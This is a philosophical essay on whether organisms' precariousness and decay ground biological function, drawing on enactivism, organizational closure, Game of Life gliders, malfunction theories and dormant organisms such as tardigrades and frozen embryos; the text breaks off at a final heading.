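*Pregnant Agencies* instead argues that organisms are precarious primarily because they must both produce themselves and keep themselves distinct from their surroundings, and too much of either would destroy them. It does not treat decay as the primary reason, since every far-from-equilibrium system tends to decay. Cells do face a tension between these two needs, which is why their membranes have to be partly permeable, while flames mostly do not. But sealing itself off would harm a cell only because its contents run down, so the tension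 seems to presuppose decay.

Gambarotto and Mossio (2022) treat the organizational account and enactivism as two branches of one theory of autonomy, each with its own naturalistic explanation of purposiveness. Only the enactive branch includes decay in its definitions.

### Breakable things and precarious things

A system is precarious if it would decay once its own activity stopped, even if nothing else changed. A vase is fragile because an outside force can break it, but it isn't precarious, because it needs no activity to stay a vase.

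Something can be very hard to break and still be precarious. No ordinary blow can stop a hurricane, but the storm usually weakens within a day or two once it moves over land and loses its supply of warm water. *A Matter of Time* points out that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable behaviour, so stability alone is a poor guide to what kind of system something is. A thermostat does not have to keep regulating anything to remain stable, and can sit switched off in a drawer for years.

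Decay without self-maintenance is common too. A thatched roof rots, and it lasts for decades only because people repair it. Like a membrane, it needs upkeep, but it does nothing to maintain itself. So the decay condition requires both that the thing would run down if left alone and that the system's own activity prevents this.

The vase also decays, only far more slowly than a membrane, so the difference between them may be one of degree. Di Paolo and Thompson concede that "all material processes are precarious if we wait long enough".

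### A toy model of decay

A small model makes the question of degree easier to see. Let C be the amount of a part that promotes its own production, such as a catalyst that helps to make more of itself. Suppose C changes at the rate

dC/dt = pC/(1 + C) − kC

Here p is the supply of energy and raw material, and k is the rate at which the part breaks down. The 1 + C in the denominator makes production level off when there is a lot of the part, because raw material becomes the limit. The amount is steady when production equals breakdown, which happens at C = p/k − 1. With p = 3 and k = 1, the steady state is C = 2, where the system makes and loses two units of the part per unit of time. If p is no larger than k, production can't keep up with breakdown, and the part disappears.

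If the supply stops (p = 0), only breakdown remains, and the amount left after time t is 2e^(−kt). With k = 1, about 0.10 is left after three time units. A much more durable part with k = 0.001, also starting at 2, is still at about 1.99 after three time units and takes 3,000 time units to fall to 0.10. The durable part needs very little upkeep, since a supply of p = 0.003 is enough to hold it at 2.

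Both parts obey the same equation, so the model sets no boundary between precarious and durable things. Whether a part is precarious depends on the size of k relative to the period of interest. Over the time T that a system has to last, a fraction e^(−kT) of an unrenewed part survives. When kT is very small, as it is for a vase over a human lifetime, upkeep makes hardly any difference. When kT is large, the system has to keep making the part or lose it. The decay condition is therefore incomplete until someone specifies T, which fits Montévil and Mossio's practice of defining constraints relative to a time scale.

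The model lets the system recover too easily. If any trace of C remains when the supply returns, C grows back, so no interruption is ever fatal. This changes if two copies of the part have to cooperate to make another, so that C²/(1 + C²) replaces C/(1 + C). With p = 3 and k = 1, there are now two steady states above zero, a stable one at about 2.62 and a tipping point at about 0.38. Below the tipping point, C falls to nothing even with the full supply. Starting from 2.62, C reaches the tipping point about 1.9 time units after the supply stops, so the system recovers from a shorter interruption but not from a longer one. With k = 0.001 and p = 0.003, it can survive an interruption a thousand times as long.

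The model still doesn't track free energy, because the symbol p lumps energy and materials together. It also has only one kind of part, so it has no network of different constraints that maintain one another. Finally, the model's capacity to turn raw material into C never wears out, so it can make more C whenever supplies are available, however little C is left. In a cell, other parts provide that capacity, and they break down too.

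Di Paolo and Thompson turn this last point into a general objection. They say that a decay term can capture precariousness only in part, because in a truly autonomous system the conditions that make the term true would themselves be precarious. They conclude that traditional computational models, including systems of equations like the one above, cannot model full autonomy. As it stands, their argument shows that such models are incomplete, which is true of all models. The problem would be deeper if no finite description could include everything that decays, but they leave open whether some other modelling technique might capture every aspect of autonomy.

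### Three kinds of fragility in the Game of Life

In the toy model, the modeller decided in advance that C exists and how quickly it decays. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, used a system in which the individual itself has to emerge, namely a glider in the Game of Life. The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which each square is either live or dead and has eight neighbours. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) states the rules:

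- A live square with fewer than two or more than three live neighbours dies.
- A live square with two or three live neighbours stays alive.
- A dead square with exactly three live neighbours becomes live.

All the squares change at once, over and over. A glider consists of five live squares:

```
. X .
. . X
X X X
```

In the first step, the top square and the bottom-left square die, because each has only one live neighbour. The other three survive, and two dead squares with three live neighbours come alive, one at the left of the middle row and one just below the bottom row. *Self-Reference, Biologic and the Structure of Reproduction* (2015) describes how the glider recovers its original form in a shifted position after four steps. The new position is one square down and one to the right. After eight steps the glider occupies none of its original squares, so its form persists while the squares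 that make it up change, much as in Jonas's organisms.

Gliders can form without anyone drawing them. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, Beer tracked how their density changes over time when the grid starts in a random state, and explained the changes by the rates at which gliders form, persist and disappear. Gliders are easy to destroy. Deleting the middle square of the bottom row in the diagram leaves only two live squares after one step and none after two.

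Beer and Di Paolo distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility, and illustrate each with the glider from the Game of Life. They argue that each kind depends on which aspects of a system are hardwired into its definition and which are emergent. Only the emergent aspects can disintegrate without continuing maintenance.

Systemic fragility concerns the individual as a whole. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024), in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, explain that a system can have it only if its identity emerges from an underlying substrate, to which it can decay when it loses its integrity. The glider qualifies because the grid remains after the glider has gone. An animal in a computer game that exists as a single entry in a list does not qualify, because the program can delete the entry but the animal has no parts that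 could separate.

Processual fragility concerns the processes that make up the individual. Each birth in a glider happens only because three neighbouring squares were live, and they were live because of earlier births and survivals. But this makes the glider's processes fragile only if a process is a particular event on the grid. The rule for births applies to every square at every step, whether or not there are any gliders, so if the process is the rule, it does not depend on the glider.

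A thermodynamically fragile system depends on free energy. When a cell's supply runs out, its reactions stop and its components break down. The standard Game of Life has no energy, so a glider can at best represent such a system. An isolated live square dies at the next step, as an unrepaired protein eventually breaks down, and the empty grid resembles equilibrium because it never changes by itself. But births use up no resources, and a glider crossing an empty, infinite grid will continue forever without any outside supply.

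A system can therefore be fragile in one of these three ways without being fragile in the others. A flask of hot coffee runs down thermodynamically, but no individual disappears when it cools. A sandcastle can collapse into the sand it emerged from, although its grains were not carrying out processes that enabled one another. A glider is fragile as an individual, and the births and survivals of its cells depend on one another, but it uses up no free energy within its own world. A living cell is fragile in all three ways, so examples from biology cannot show which kind of fragility is essential to intrinsic function. In the argument for the requirement, the claim that the parts "would run down" seems to mean that they would decay physically, but a system can depend on its own activity without being subject to physical decay.

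### Deriving the glider's limits from its organization

If a system can disintegrate, there must be limits to what it can survive. Biologists usually put such limits into their models by hand. McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2025), in *Matters of Life and Death in Computational Cell Biology*, describe a model of *E. coli* exposed to antibiotics in which a cell dies when a hole in its wall passes a critical size. In some models of tumours, tissue dies when oxygen falls below a threshold. Other models don't define exactly when a cell is dead. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby pictured these limits as the boundary of a region in the space of an organism's essential variables, such as body temperature. The organism exists only while these variables stay inside the region.

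McShaffrey and colleagues call such imposed limits extrinsic. Intrinsic limits follow from how the system works. Beer and colleagues derived a set of intrinsic limits for the glider, and say that nobody had done this before for any emergent individual.

They began by listing the glider's processes. Each process determines a square's next state from the current states of that square and its eight neighbours. It may make a dead square live, make a live one dead, or leave the square unchanged. The output of one process becomes part of the input of others, so one can draw arrows from each process to those it enables. For a glider on an empty grid, these arrows form a closed network.

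Because real grids are rarely empty, Beer and colleagues replaced the processes at the glider's edge with partial ones, in which the state of some squares is unknown. The full network has 352 processes and 5,912 links. Thirty-two processes receive links but send none, so they fall outside the closure. They correspond to squares that the glider leaves behind as waste.

The network shows which processes depend on which, but not where they are. Beer and colleagues showed that the spatial arrangement can be recovered from the dependencies, because each process restricts which others can lie beside it. The reconstruction has sixteen pieces, which match the sixteen configurations of a glider (two shapes, each with four orientations and two mirror images). Merging the links between any two configurations gives a map of the changes a glider can survive. Six classes of surroundings produce these changes,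 and any others destroy the glider. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* had already divided disturbances into destructive and nondestructive ones, but the later paper derives this division from the network of dependencies.

To describe the limits completely, Beer and colleagues considered a patch of 78 squares: the glider, its immediate surroundings and a further layer around those. The outer layer matters because the glider moves into squares whose next state partly depends on it. The patch has 2⁷⁸ possible states, of which about 144,000 trillion have a glider at the centre. The glider still exists after one step in about 183 trillion of these, or roughly one in 786, and disintegrates in the rest.

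This ratio counts every state of the surroundings equally, including the many that are crowded with live squares. Grids in the Game of Life tend to become sparse, so a typical glider's chance of surviving each step is not 1 in 786. The division between surroundings the glider survives and those it doesn't, however, follows from the rules and the glider's organization, regardless of how often each state occurs and without anyone choosing a number at which the glider dies.

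Unlike Ashby's fixed set of essential variables, the squares that matter to a glider change from one transition to the next and include some that don't belong to it. Beer and colleagues also compare their result with Di Paolo's adaptivity, the ability of some organisms to tell whether they are approaching the limits of their existence and to respond. A glider's outermost surroundings help determine whether it survives, but they don't affect it until it is too late to matter. So a system can have limits of its own without being able to detect them.

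The observer still has some choice about what counts as survival. Beer and colleagues count a glider as destroyed if anything disrupts its organization, and they acknowledge that counting it as a survivor whenever it re-forms immediately would move the boundary. The same choice arises for a two-by-two block of live squares. Deleting a corner leaves three squares with two live neighbours each, so they survive, and the missing corner has three live neighbours, so it comes back at the next step. The rules don't determine whether the block survived an injury or a new block replaced it.

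*Biological Organisation and Viability* (Gaul, 2025) extended the method to automata in which each square responds to a larger neighbourhood, and then to one on a continuous plane with no separate squares. The earlier paper had described the continuous case as an unsolved problem, because a network of distinct processes has no obvious counterpart there. Applying the method to living cells is much further off. McShaffrey and colleagues say that nobody can currently model a cell from its molecular interactions up, so modellers still have to declare that the cell exists and decide what would kill it.

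### Whether precariousness has to be thermodynamic

Some authors think that only physical decay counts as the required kind of precariousness. *Every body's gotta eat*, a doctoral thesis on why autonomous systems cannot live by minimizing prediction errors alone, argues that the only systems whose own existence is the goal of what they do are those that must keep seeking energy to rebuild the constraints that embody them, because those constraints would otherwise disintegrate for good. *Life as Plasmas* likewise bases norms on thermodynamic precariousness. Whether any kind of precariousness can produce norms is a further question, but if one can, these authors expect it to be the kind that organisms have because they are made of perishable material.

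Many enactivists apply precariousness more widely. Thompson and Stapleton, in *Making Sense of Sense Making* (2009), take the living cell as the standard case of an autonomous system, but also list as candidates the nervous system and sensorimotor systems (organized loops of perception and movement). *The Enactive Approach to Habits* extends the idea from metabolism to habits. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022), in *Laying down a forking path*, quote the philosopher Julian Kiverstein's view that patterns of sensorimotor engagement "exhibit just the same properties of operational closure and precariousness" as the basic processes that keep a body stable.

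Smoking shows why a habit might be a candidate for precariousness. Each cigarette strengthens the craving and the associations that lead to the next one, so the habit helps to maintain the conditions for its own repetition. If the person stops, the craving usually weakens over weeks or months, so the habit can end while the body continues to work. The habit can also grow stronger while smoking damages the body that supports it. Different processes evidently maintain the habit and the body, so it makes sense to ask what the habit itself needs to continue.

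Jonas had allowed for this when he wrote that a feeling animal tries to preserve itself as a feeling animal, not merely as a thing that metabolizes. On this view, new ways of living create new things that can be lost.

Some habits are more precarious than others. Someone who hasn't ridden a bicycle for twenty years can usually still ride one, so the skill hardly depends on practice over that period, and its k in the toy model is small. Smoking and cycling differ much as a fast-decaying protein differs from a durable one, so the enactive account needs a time scale as much as the chemical one does.

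The two sides also disagree less about the examples than they seem to. Thompson and Stapleton define an autonomous system as thermodynamically open, which means that energy or matter must flow through it, whatever kind of process forms its closed network. Every known habit belongs to a living body, whose brain cells must keep replacing proteins and burning fuel. Habits therefore show that a precarious pattern need not be a metabolic network, but they do not show that precariousness can exist without underlying physical decay. Di Paolo and Thompson call precariousness an "unavoidable aspect of materiality".

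A system whose support is much more durable than its activity would be a better test. Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017), in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, argue that a physically built Turing machine, a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, already has operational closure, and they suggest that someone could design a precarious one. When an ordinary Turing machine stops computing, its activity ends at once, but the tape and the reading head remain. On a thermodynamic view, a designer would have to make those parts decay unless the computation kept them in repair. If precariousness only requires that the processes depend on one another, the designer might only have to arrange the computation so that its steps could not continue separately, as is already the case for gliders on a grid that never wears out.

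## From the risk of decay to a standard of proper working

Even if the steps of a running computation depend on one another as closely as the squares of a glider do, it doesn't follow that any of the steps can go wrong. Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, points out that a planet drifting out of its orbit does nothing wrong, whereas a heart can pump badly. The Basque group and the enactivists both hope to derive standards like the heart's from the fact that a living thing must keep acting to exist.

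### How existence is supposed to set a standard

An adult might eat 70 millimoles of potassium a day, while all the fluid outside the body's cells contains only about 60. If a day's intake stayed in that fluid, the concentration would more than double, which can stop the heart. Cells absorb some of the excess for a while, but over time the body has to get rid of about as much potassium as it takes in, mostly through the kidneys.

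1. The body will break down unless certain conditions hold, such as a low concentration of potassium in the blood.
2. These conditions hold only because of the body's own activity, so the body exists only if that activity achieves certain results.
3. Those results are what the activity has to achieve, whatever anyone wants from it.
4. The kidneys produce one of the results, and the body in turn grows and maintains the kidneys.
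5. A kidney that excretes too little potassium is therefore working badly, by a standard that comes from the body itself.

In the third step, Mossio and colleagues write that "the conditions of existence of its constitutive processes and organization are the norms" for a system's activity. They reason that the activity has intrinsic relevance for the system because the system's existence depends on it.

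Bich contrasts this with a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. The marble tends towards an end state, but it would still be a marble if it got stuck halfway, whereas a body whose potassium kept rising would soon die. The standard isn't arbitrary because it picks out results that affect whether the system exists.

It is less clear that these results are norms. In the second step, the body "must" excrete potassium to carry on, just as a fire must have oxygen. In the third step, "must" seems to mean that the body is supposed to excrete it. Someone can accept that kidneys are necessary for survival without accepting that survival sets a standard for them, and the argument gives no further reason for the change in meaning.

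The standard also applies to things that have no function. Mossio and colleagues call oxygen, food and gravity useful to an organism but not functional, because the organism does not produce them. We can say what oxygen does for an animal and whether there is enough of it. But the animal's need doesn't explain why the oxygen is there, whereas it does explain, at least in part, why the animal has a kidney.

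### A cell whose parts never wear out

To see what decay adds to closure, suppose a cell builds itself in the usual way. Its enzymes make the membrane, the membrane keeps the enzymes together, and different parts do different jobs. But its finished molecules never decay, so once the cell is fully grown it doesn't have to replace any of them.

If nothing else in the cell runs down either, its parts do nothing to maintain it. The ion pumps, for example, need not pump, because the ions stay where they are. The first clause of the organizational definition therefore fails, and both sides should presumably agree that the parts have no functions.

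The harder case is a cell whose parts never decay but whose activity can stop. Its ions still leak and its fuel still runs out. If the pumps fail, the reactions stop, but every enzyme remains intact, and the cell could start again if somebody restored the ions and the fuel. Some real organisms come close to this, since they can halt their metabolism and later resume it.

People who think that decay is essential could disagree about the everlasting cell's pumps. An enactivist who defines an autonomous system as a network of processes can say that the cell's processes are still precarious, so the pumps still have something to keep going. But *Every body's gotta eat* holds that a system has something at stake only when the structures that embody it would disintegrate for good. On that view, the everlasting cell has nothing at stake in whether its pumps work.

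The closure view's own definition creates a problem for it, because it requires the organization to produce *and maintain* the part. In a note, Mossio and colleagues suggest that this could distinguish biological traits from artefacts, since an organism may produce an artefact without having to maintain it. By that test, the enzymes of the everlasting cell would be its artefacts, like a carpenter's handmade hammer, because the cell produced them but doesn't have to maintain them. A defender could reply that a part that needs no upkeep meets the requirement trivially, or that it is enough for the enzymes to have once built one another. The second reply makes the function depend on the cell's past, which is what Mossio and colleagues object to in selected-effects theories.

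A defender could also point out that the cell still needs its enzymes to grow and divide. Supporting growth and division may well be a function, but the argument from existence can't supply the standard for it, because the cell would go on existing if it stopped growing. *A Matter of Time* avoids the problem by describing the constraints that make up an organism as acting, decaying and needing regeneration, so its theory doesn't cover the everlasting cell.

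I think the example shows that closure specifies which parts make which, while decay explains why the making has to continue. This need comes in degrees, as in the toy model of decay, and if nothing breaks down, the system doesn't have to do anything.

### Whether ceasing to exist is bad for the system

Rain can put out a wildfire, but few people would say it harms the fire. Mossio and colleagues accept that a flame has norms in their sense, so having such norms can't be enough to give something interests.

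Some philosophers think functions do require interests. Garson's *Against Organizational Functions* (2017) discusses Mark Bedau's argument about clay crystals that replicate and pass on their features. Bedau held that these features have no functions because nothing can benefit or harm a crystal. Peter McLaughlin accordingly requires that a part's activity benefit the system. Garson objects that McLaughlin never explains what it takes for a system to have a good of its own, and suspects that any careful explanation would go beyond the value-neutral terms of a naturalistic theory.

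Defenders of the organizational account can answer that they need only a standard of success, not a benefit. Barandiaran describes norms as conditions that must already have been met for there to be an organism to observe. On his view, norms are not additional causes: the kidney's activity affects the body, and the norm is a description of what that activity must achieve. This avoids anything mysterious but leaves open why meeting the conditions should matter to the organism.

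Enactivists go further and hold that living things have a stake in their own survival. Maturana, who helped found the theory of autopoiesis, thought that purposes belong to an observer's description of an organism and not to the organism. Both approaches begin with self-production but disagree about whether value follows from it. *Living systems* compares them on whether the language of purpose and value suits living things when it suits so little else in nature.

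Some parts also work properly by bringing a system to an end. In a human embryo, the cells between the developing fingers die when their own enzymes dismantle them from inside. A defender of the organizational account can say that these enzymes serve the embryo, not the cell. Reproductive organs are harder to explain, because an animal can live without reproducing. Mossio and colleagues propose that these organs help to maintain a larger system that extends over generations, but concede that nobody has yet worked out a theory of such systems. Bich describes a later version, in which parents and offspring are stages of one continuing organization, and reports the criticism that the organizational account is ultimately a historical theory. If the larger system sets the standard, the individual's risk of decay isn't the only source of norms, even for living things.

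### Better and worse before death

If the only standard is continued existence, an organism meets it fully until it dies. A person with a temperature of 41°C exists just as much as a person at 37°C, but is doing worse.

In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, Di Paolo (2005) objected that self-production isn't enough to give an organism a point of view on its surroundings. It explains why some events destroy a bacterium and others don't, but not how one survivable situation could be better for the bacterium than another. Di Paolo's solution was adaptivity, a system's ability to tell that it is nearing the limits of its existence and respond. An adaptive system's situation is better or worse by a measure that the system itself uses.

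Bich makes a similar concession. He calls the organizational account of purpose "very minimal" and adds regulation to it. For example, a mammal's pancreas starts to release insulin when the animal sees food, before its blood sugar rises. The body thus meets its conditions of existence and also adjusts how it meets them.

Adaptivity explains how an organism can respond when its situation gets worse, but its situation can also get worse without any response. For example, carbon monoxide takes the place of oxygen on haemoglobin. The sensors that drive breathing respond mainly to carbon dioxide and to the oxygen dissolved in the blood, neither of which changes much at first, so a person can lose consciousness without ever feeling short of breath. The person is in growing danger even though the body doesn't detect it, so there must be some measure of better and worse that doesn't depend on detection.

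### Defining malfunction

A theory of function also has to allow for parts that fail. This is a problem for the organizational account, on which a part has a function only if it contributes to maintaining the system. A kidney that has stopped filtering doesn't contribute, so it seems to have no function and therefore to be incapable of malfunctioning.

Mossio and colleagues respond by assigning functions to types of parts within classes of systems. Kidneys contribute to the way humans typically live by filtering blood, and a particular kidney is dysfunctional if the body still produces it but it doesn't filter blood. Whether a part is dysfunctional depends on how we sort systems into classes, which they accept varies with context.

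Saborido, Moreno and Mossio later tied malfunction to regulation. In their example, the nervous system prepares the body to run from danger and the heart pumps harder, but a coronary artery fails to widen enough. The artery works well enough for a body at rest, so it still has a function, but it malfunctions because it does not widen as regulation requires. Barandiaran objects that this account excludes too much. An artery too narrow even for a resting body would not count as malfunctioning, and neither would a nervous system that failed to react to the danger.

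His alternative, which builds on work with Matthew Egbert in 2014, starts from viability, the range of conditions within which a system can go on existing. He illustrates it with a simple model of a cell that has a stock of internal chemicals, A, and a supply of food, F. If F is below about 4, A falls to zero and the cell dies. With more food, A settles at a healthy level, unless it has already dropped too low to recover. This divides the cell's possible states into three regions:

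- In the **viable** region, the cell will survive if its food supply stays as it is.
- In the **precarious** region, it is alive but will die unless the food supply increases in time.
- In the **terminal** region, it is still alive, but no increase can save it.

Every state in the precarious region has a smallest steady rate of increase in F that would avoid death. Barandiaran calls the full set of these minimum rates the normative field. The closer a cell is to starving, the faster the increase it needs. This also gives a measure of danger for the person breathing carbon monoxide.

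A part works properly if its effects go in the direction the field requires, and it can fail in several ways. Suppose an animal is getting dangerously cold. A mechanism that warms it too slowly is *subfunctional*, one that cools it further is *malfunctional*, and one that does nothing is *nonfunctional*. Doing nothing is not a failure when the animal is warm enough.

Knowing that something has gone wrong isn't enough to identify which part is failing. If a bacterium is taking in too little food, its membrane may be absorbing food too slowly, or the cell may be swimming in the wrong direction. Barandiaran suggests varying what each part does, within its physical limits, to find which change would restore the supply. He treats this as an open problem and accepts that mapping the whole normative field of a real organism may not be feasible.

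Compensation is a harder test because when one kidney fails, the other takes on more work and the blood stays clean. Barandiaran argues that the failed kidney is still dysfunctional because the extra work gradually scars the healthy one, which reduces the body's viability. But most people who donate a kidney stay healthy, and if compensation didn't reduce viability, his method would give no basis for calling the failed part dysfunctional.

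Decay plays a larger role in this definition than it did in the original argument. A precarious state is one in which the system will run down unless something changes, so a system that couldn't run down would have no precarious states, and its parts could never fail to work properly. Decay also determines how long the system has to recover. In the toy model with a tipping point, a system that has fallen to 1 has half as long to restore a lost supply as one still at its steady level.

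But the mathematics also applies to systems that aren't chemical. A household that spends more than it earns, for example, will run out of money unless its income rises in time. Barandiaran excludes such cases by requiring that the parts belong to a self-maintaining organization in which each relies on what the others do. Running down therefore explains why the standards have degrees and deadlines, while this mutual dependence, or closure, explains whose standards they are.

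### The objection that too many things qualify

The organizational account may also give functions to things that shouldn't have them. Garson begins with Christopher Boorse's 1976 example of a laboratory hose that leaks a poisonous gas, which knocks out every scientist who tries to seal the leak. The leak persists because it knocks out the scientists, but doing so is not its function.

The requirement that a system have different parts with different jobs is supposed to exclude such cases, so Garson proposes panic disorder as a counterexample that meets it. Someone feels light-headed during yoga, mistakes it for a heart attack and panics. Afterwards they watch for odd sensations, and so notice more of them. They also avoid yoga, and so never learn that the light-headedness was harmless. Vigilance, false belief, avoidance and the attacks themselves each help keep the disorder going in a different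 way. Yet it seems wrong to say that the function of a panic attack is to make people more vigilant.

The decay condition doesn't help rule out panic disorder. The disorder can fade if the person stops avoiding yoga and finds that nothing terrible happens, so its parts do depend on one another. By the standards that some enactivists apply to habits, it looks like a good candidate for a precarious, self-sustaining pattern.

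One reply is that the parts of the disorder sustain one another's activity, as balls on a frictionless billiard table could, but don't build one another. The body produces and maintains the brain cells involved. Montévil and Mossio also hold that a loop of constraints does not realize closure if it belongs to a larger closed system, as the panic loop belongs to a body. Garson anticipates a reply of this kind and objects that the account was meant to cover ecosystems as well as organisms, so it can't simply privilege the organism. The rule about larger systems isn't specific to organisms, which partly answers him. Taken literally, however, it also seems to deny closure to a single liver cell, whose parts depend on one another much as a bacterium's do.

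Another way to defend closure is to treat it as a theoretical model, like the idealized engine that the physicist Sadi Carnot used to study the limits of real ones. Such a model is general because it leaves out detail, so it will fit some odd cases. On this view, biologists should judge it by the research it makes possible rather than by those cases. Montévil and the cancer researcher Ana Soto, for instance, have used closure to model how breast cells grow in a gel, where the cells rearrange the fibres around them and the fibres then constrain other cells.

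This is a reasonable defence of closure as a tool for biologists, but it weakens the requirement that a part has an intrinsic function *only if* its system meets certain conditions. A model's usefulness for studying cells can't establish that nothing else has functions.

### Past selection instead of present decay

Garson instead concludes from these examples that function should be based on selection rather than persistence. On a selected-effects theory, the leak has no function because nothing selected leaks for knocking out scientists. Malfunction is also easy to define, since a kidney malfunctions when it can't do what past kidneys were selected for. Decay plays no role, so the enzymes of the everlasting cell would keep their functions as long as they had the right ancestors.

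The two theories disagree most clearly about changes in what a trait does. Most mammals stop making lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar, after weaning. The first adult with a mutation that kept the enzyme active could get more nourishment from milk. On the organizational account, the enzyme had a function in that adult straight away, whereas on a strict selected-effects theory it acquired its adult function only once selection had favoured the mutation. When a trait has stopped being useful, a selected-effects theory may still assign it a function, but Mossio and colleagues say only that it *had* one.

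Barandiaran argues that selection comes too late to create functions, since natural selection favoured hearts that pumped well only because pumping was already keeping animals alive. A selectionist can reply that a benefit is not yet a function, and that history is needed to tell the two apart. Barandiaran instead distinguishes them by asking whether the organism's other parts rely on the benefit.

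Biologists' usage supports both sides. Bich notes that biologists often identify a part's function from how an organism works now, and reconstruct its evolution afterwards. But Garson points out that when biologists say that zebra stripes deter biting flies, they often mean to explain why zebras have stripes. The theories may explain different things, one how an individual keeps its parts and the other how a kind of part became common. In that case, the decay condition is at most a requirement for one kind of function.

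The choice of theory makes a large difference for programs. Garson's *What Biological Functions Are and Why They Matter* (2019) defends a broader theory on which natural selection is only one kind of selection, and which also covers things that persist because they did better than their rivals. Programmers copy and keep garbage collectors that free memory reliably and abandon those that don't, so a garbage collector could have the function of freeing memory, however durable the hardware. The case for trained programs is less clear. Training usually adjusts a single neural network's numerical settings little by little to reduce its errors, which does not obviously select among competitors. The case for selection is stronger if developers train several versions and keep the best. These functions would come from a program's history, not from any need to keep itself going, and they need not serve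 anyone's purposes. For example, a computer virus's copying routine would have the function of copying the virus, because earlier copies spread by means of it, even if the virus's author wrote the routine by mistake.

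## Dormant organisms and long-lasting body parts

On a selected-effects theory, an animal that dries out for ten years and then revives keeps its functions the whole time, because its ancestry stays the same. The organizational account has more trouble with this case, because it derives functions from how an animal maintains itself, and a dried-out animal isn't doing that. Some organisms can almost completely stop their metabolism, and others have parts that they make once and never replace, so it is unclear whether the energy, production and decay conditions hold even for living things.

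### Organisms that stop

Tardigrades, or water bears, are eight-legged animals, mostly under a millimetre long, and many live in moss. When the moss dries, they contract into a compact shape called a tun. According to *The Physical, Chemical and Physiological Limits of Life*, water can fall to between 1 and 3 per cent of their weight. They also use almost no oxygen in this state, which *Mechanisms of Desiccation Tolerance* takes as a sign that their metabolism has stopped or nearly stopped. Adding water revives them.

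Dormant tardigrades don't survive forever. *How long can tardigrades survive in the anhydrobiotic state?* (Roszkowska, Gołdyn and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which researchers stored dried lichen and checked the tardigrades in it 20 times over 1,604 days. Survival in one species fell from 91 per cent to almost zero. The best-documented survival record for any dried tardigrade is about 20 years. Roszkowska and colleagues also dried animals from five populations for up to 240 days, and found that those that stayed dry longer took longer to recover. Short dry periods seem to do very little harm. In another experiment the paper describes, animals that repeatedly dried out for a week at a time lived about as long, not counting the dry weeks, as animals that stayed wet.

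The bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* forms spores when it starves. Youk (2026), in *Dry versus wet dormancy*, reports that water makes up about 35 per cent of the core of a dormant spore, against 80 per cent after the spore germinates. A fluorescent protein has a diffusion coefficient above 10⁻⁸ cm² per second in a germinated spore, but at most 10⁻¹² in a dormant one. At these rates, a protein crosses half a micrometre in a few hundredths of a second in the germinated spore and needs at least seven minutes in the dormant one. Most biologists think that these spores contain no usable ATP, yet spores of this group can survive for hundreds of years, according to *Role of Bacillus subtilis Spore Core Water Content and pH*.

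Some dormant cells stay slightly active. Youk describes yeast spores that stay wet and keep making a little RNA and protein even in a salt solution without food. They gradually lose the enzymes that copy genes into RNA, and with them the ability to revive. *A Waking Review* considers it unclear whether dormant spores of the soil bacterium *Streptomyces* have any metabolism, although in one experiment they seemed to get energy by oxidizing hydrogen from the air.

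Fertility clinics store human embryos in liquid nitrogen at −196°C. Most now use vitrification, which turns the fluid in and around the cells into a glass instead of ice. Newsday (2025) reported the birth of a boy from an embryo stored for 11,148 days, or more than 30 years. *Effect of cryopreservation duration on pregnancy outcomes in embryos* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined 23 studies covering about 254,000 transfers. The odds that an embryo survived thawing were 16 per cent lower after five years in storage. Compared with embryos stored for up to three months, the odds of a live birth were 28 per cent lower after more than a year but only 20 per cent lower after more than two. If storage itself caused the decline, the odds should keep falling. Clinics usually transfer the best embryos first, so those left in storage may have been worse to begin with, but the studies did not report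 embryo quality consistently enough to check.

The longest pause on record for an animal is much less certain. *A novel nematode species from the Siberian permafrost shares adaptive mechanisms* (Shatilovich, Gade and colleagues, 2023) describes living nematodes, or roundworms, found in two of more than 300 permafrost samples. One group came from a rodent burrow 40 metres below the surface and has since bred for over 100 generations in the laboratory. Radiocarbon dating put plant material from the burrow at about 46,000 years old. Shatilovich and colleagues believe the ground never thawed, which would make the worms equally old, but they did not date the worms themselves.

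### Why cold and dryness stop the clock

Shatilovich and colleagues also tested larvae of the laboratory worm *C. elegans*. Larvae that they dried and kept at room temperature were mostly dead after about ten days, and larvae that they froze at −80°C without drying died at once. Larvae that they dried and then froze showed no significant drop in survival after 480 days.

Temperature makes this much difference because the rate of a chemical reaction depends on it exponentially. The Arrhenius equation gives the rate as

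k = A e^(−E/RT)

Here E is the energy barrier that molecules must cross to react, T is the absolute temperature, R is the gas constant and A is a constant for the reaction. With a barrier of 50 kilojoules per mole, a reaction runs about 40,000 times more slowly at −80°C than at 20°C. In liquid nitrogen it runs more than 10²⁵ times more slowly than at body temperature. Less of the reaction would happen in thirty years of storage in liquid nitrogen than happens at body temperature in the time a chemical bond takes to vibrate once. The equation is only a rough guide at such low temperatures, but it seems fair to describe the reaction as "stopped".

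Permafrost is much warmer, and at −10°C the same reaction runs only about ten times more slowly than at 20°C. Even a barrier four times as high would extend ten days to no more than about three centuries. So either the permafrost worms protect themselves far better than dried *C. elegans* larvae do, or they are younger than the plants around them. The embryos are stronger evidence because clinics know when they froze them.

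A frozen embryo isn't at equilibrium, because its sugars and fats could still react with oxygen if the cold didn't prevent it. But it fails the energy condition, because it lasts for decades without any flow of energy. In the toy model of decay, freezing cuts off the supply but also makes the breakdown rate extremely small, so the embryo can survive for a very long time. It can't last forever, because background radiation keeps breaking molecules that the embryo cannot repair until it thaws. *Delivering embryos following 10 years of cryopreservation, using unpaired freeze/thaw techniques* mentions theoretical estimates that embryos could last several thousand years, which nobody has confirmed.

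The decay condition also fails while the embryo is frozen, because its parts hold together without any activity of its own. The tank needs continuing activity, since liquid nitrogen boils away and someone has to replace it. In March 2018, a storage tank at a clinic near Cleveland warmed over a weekend, and patients lost more than 4,000 eggs and embryos. As with the compost heap, precariousness depends on circumstances, so an embryo is precarious in the womb but not in a working tank.

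### Whether a frozen pump has a function

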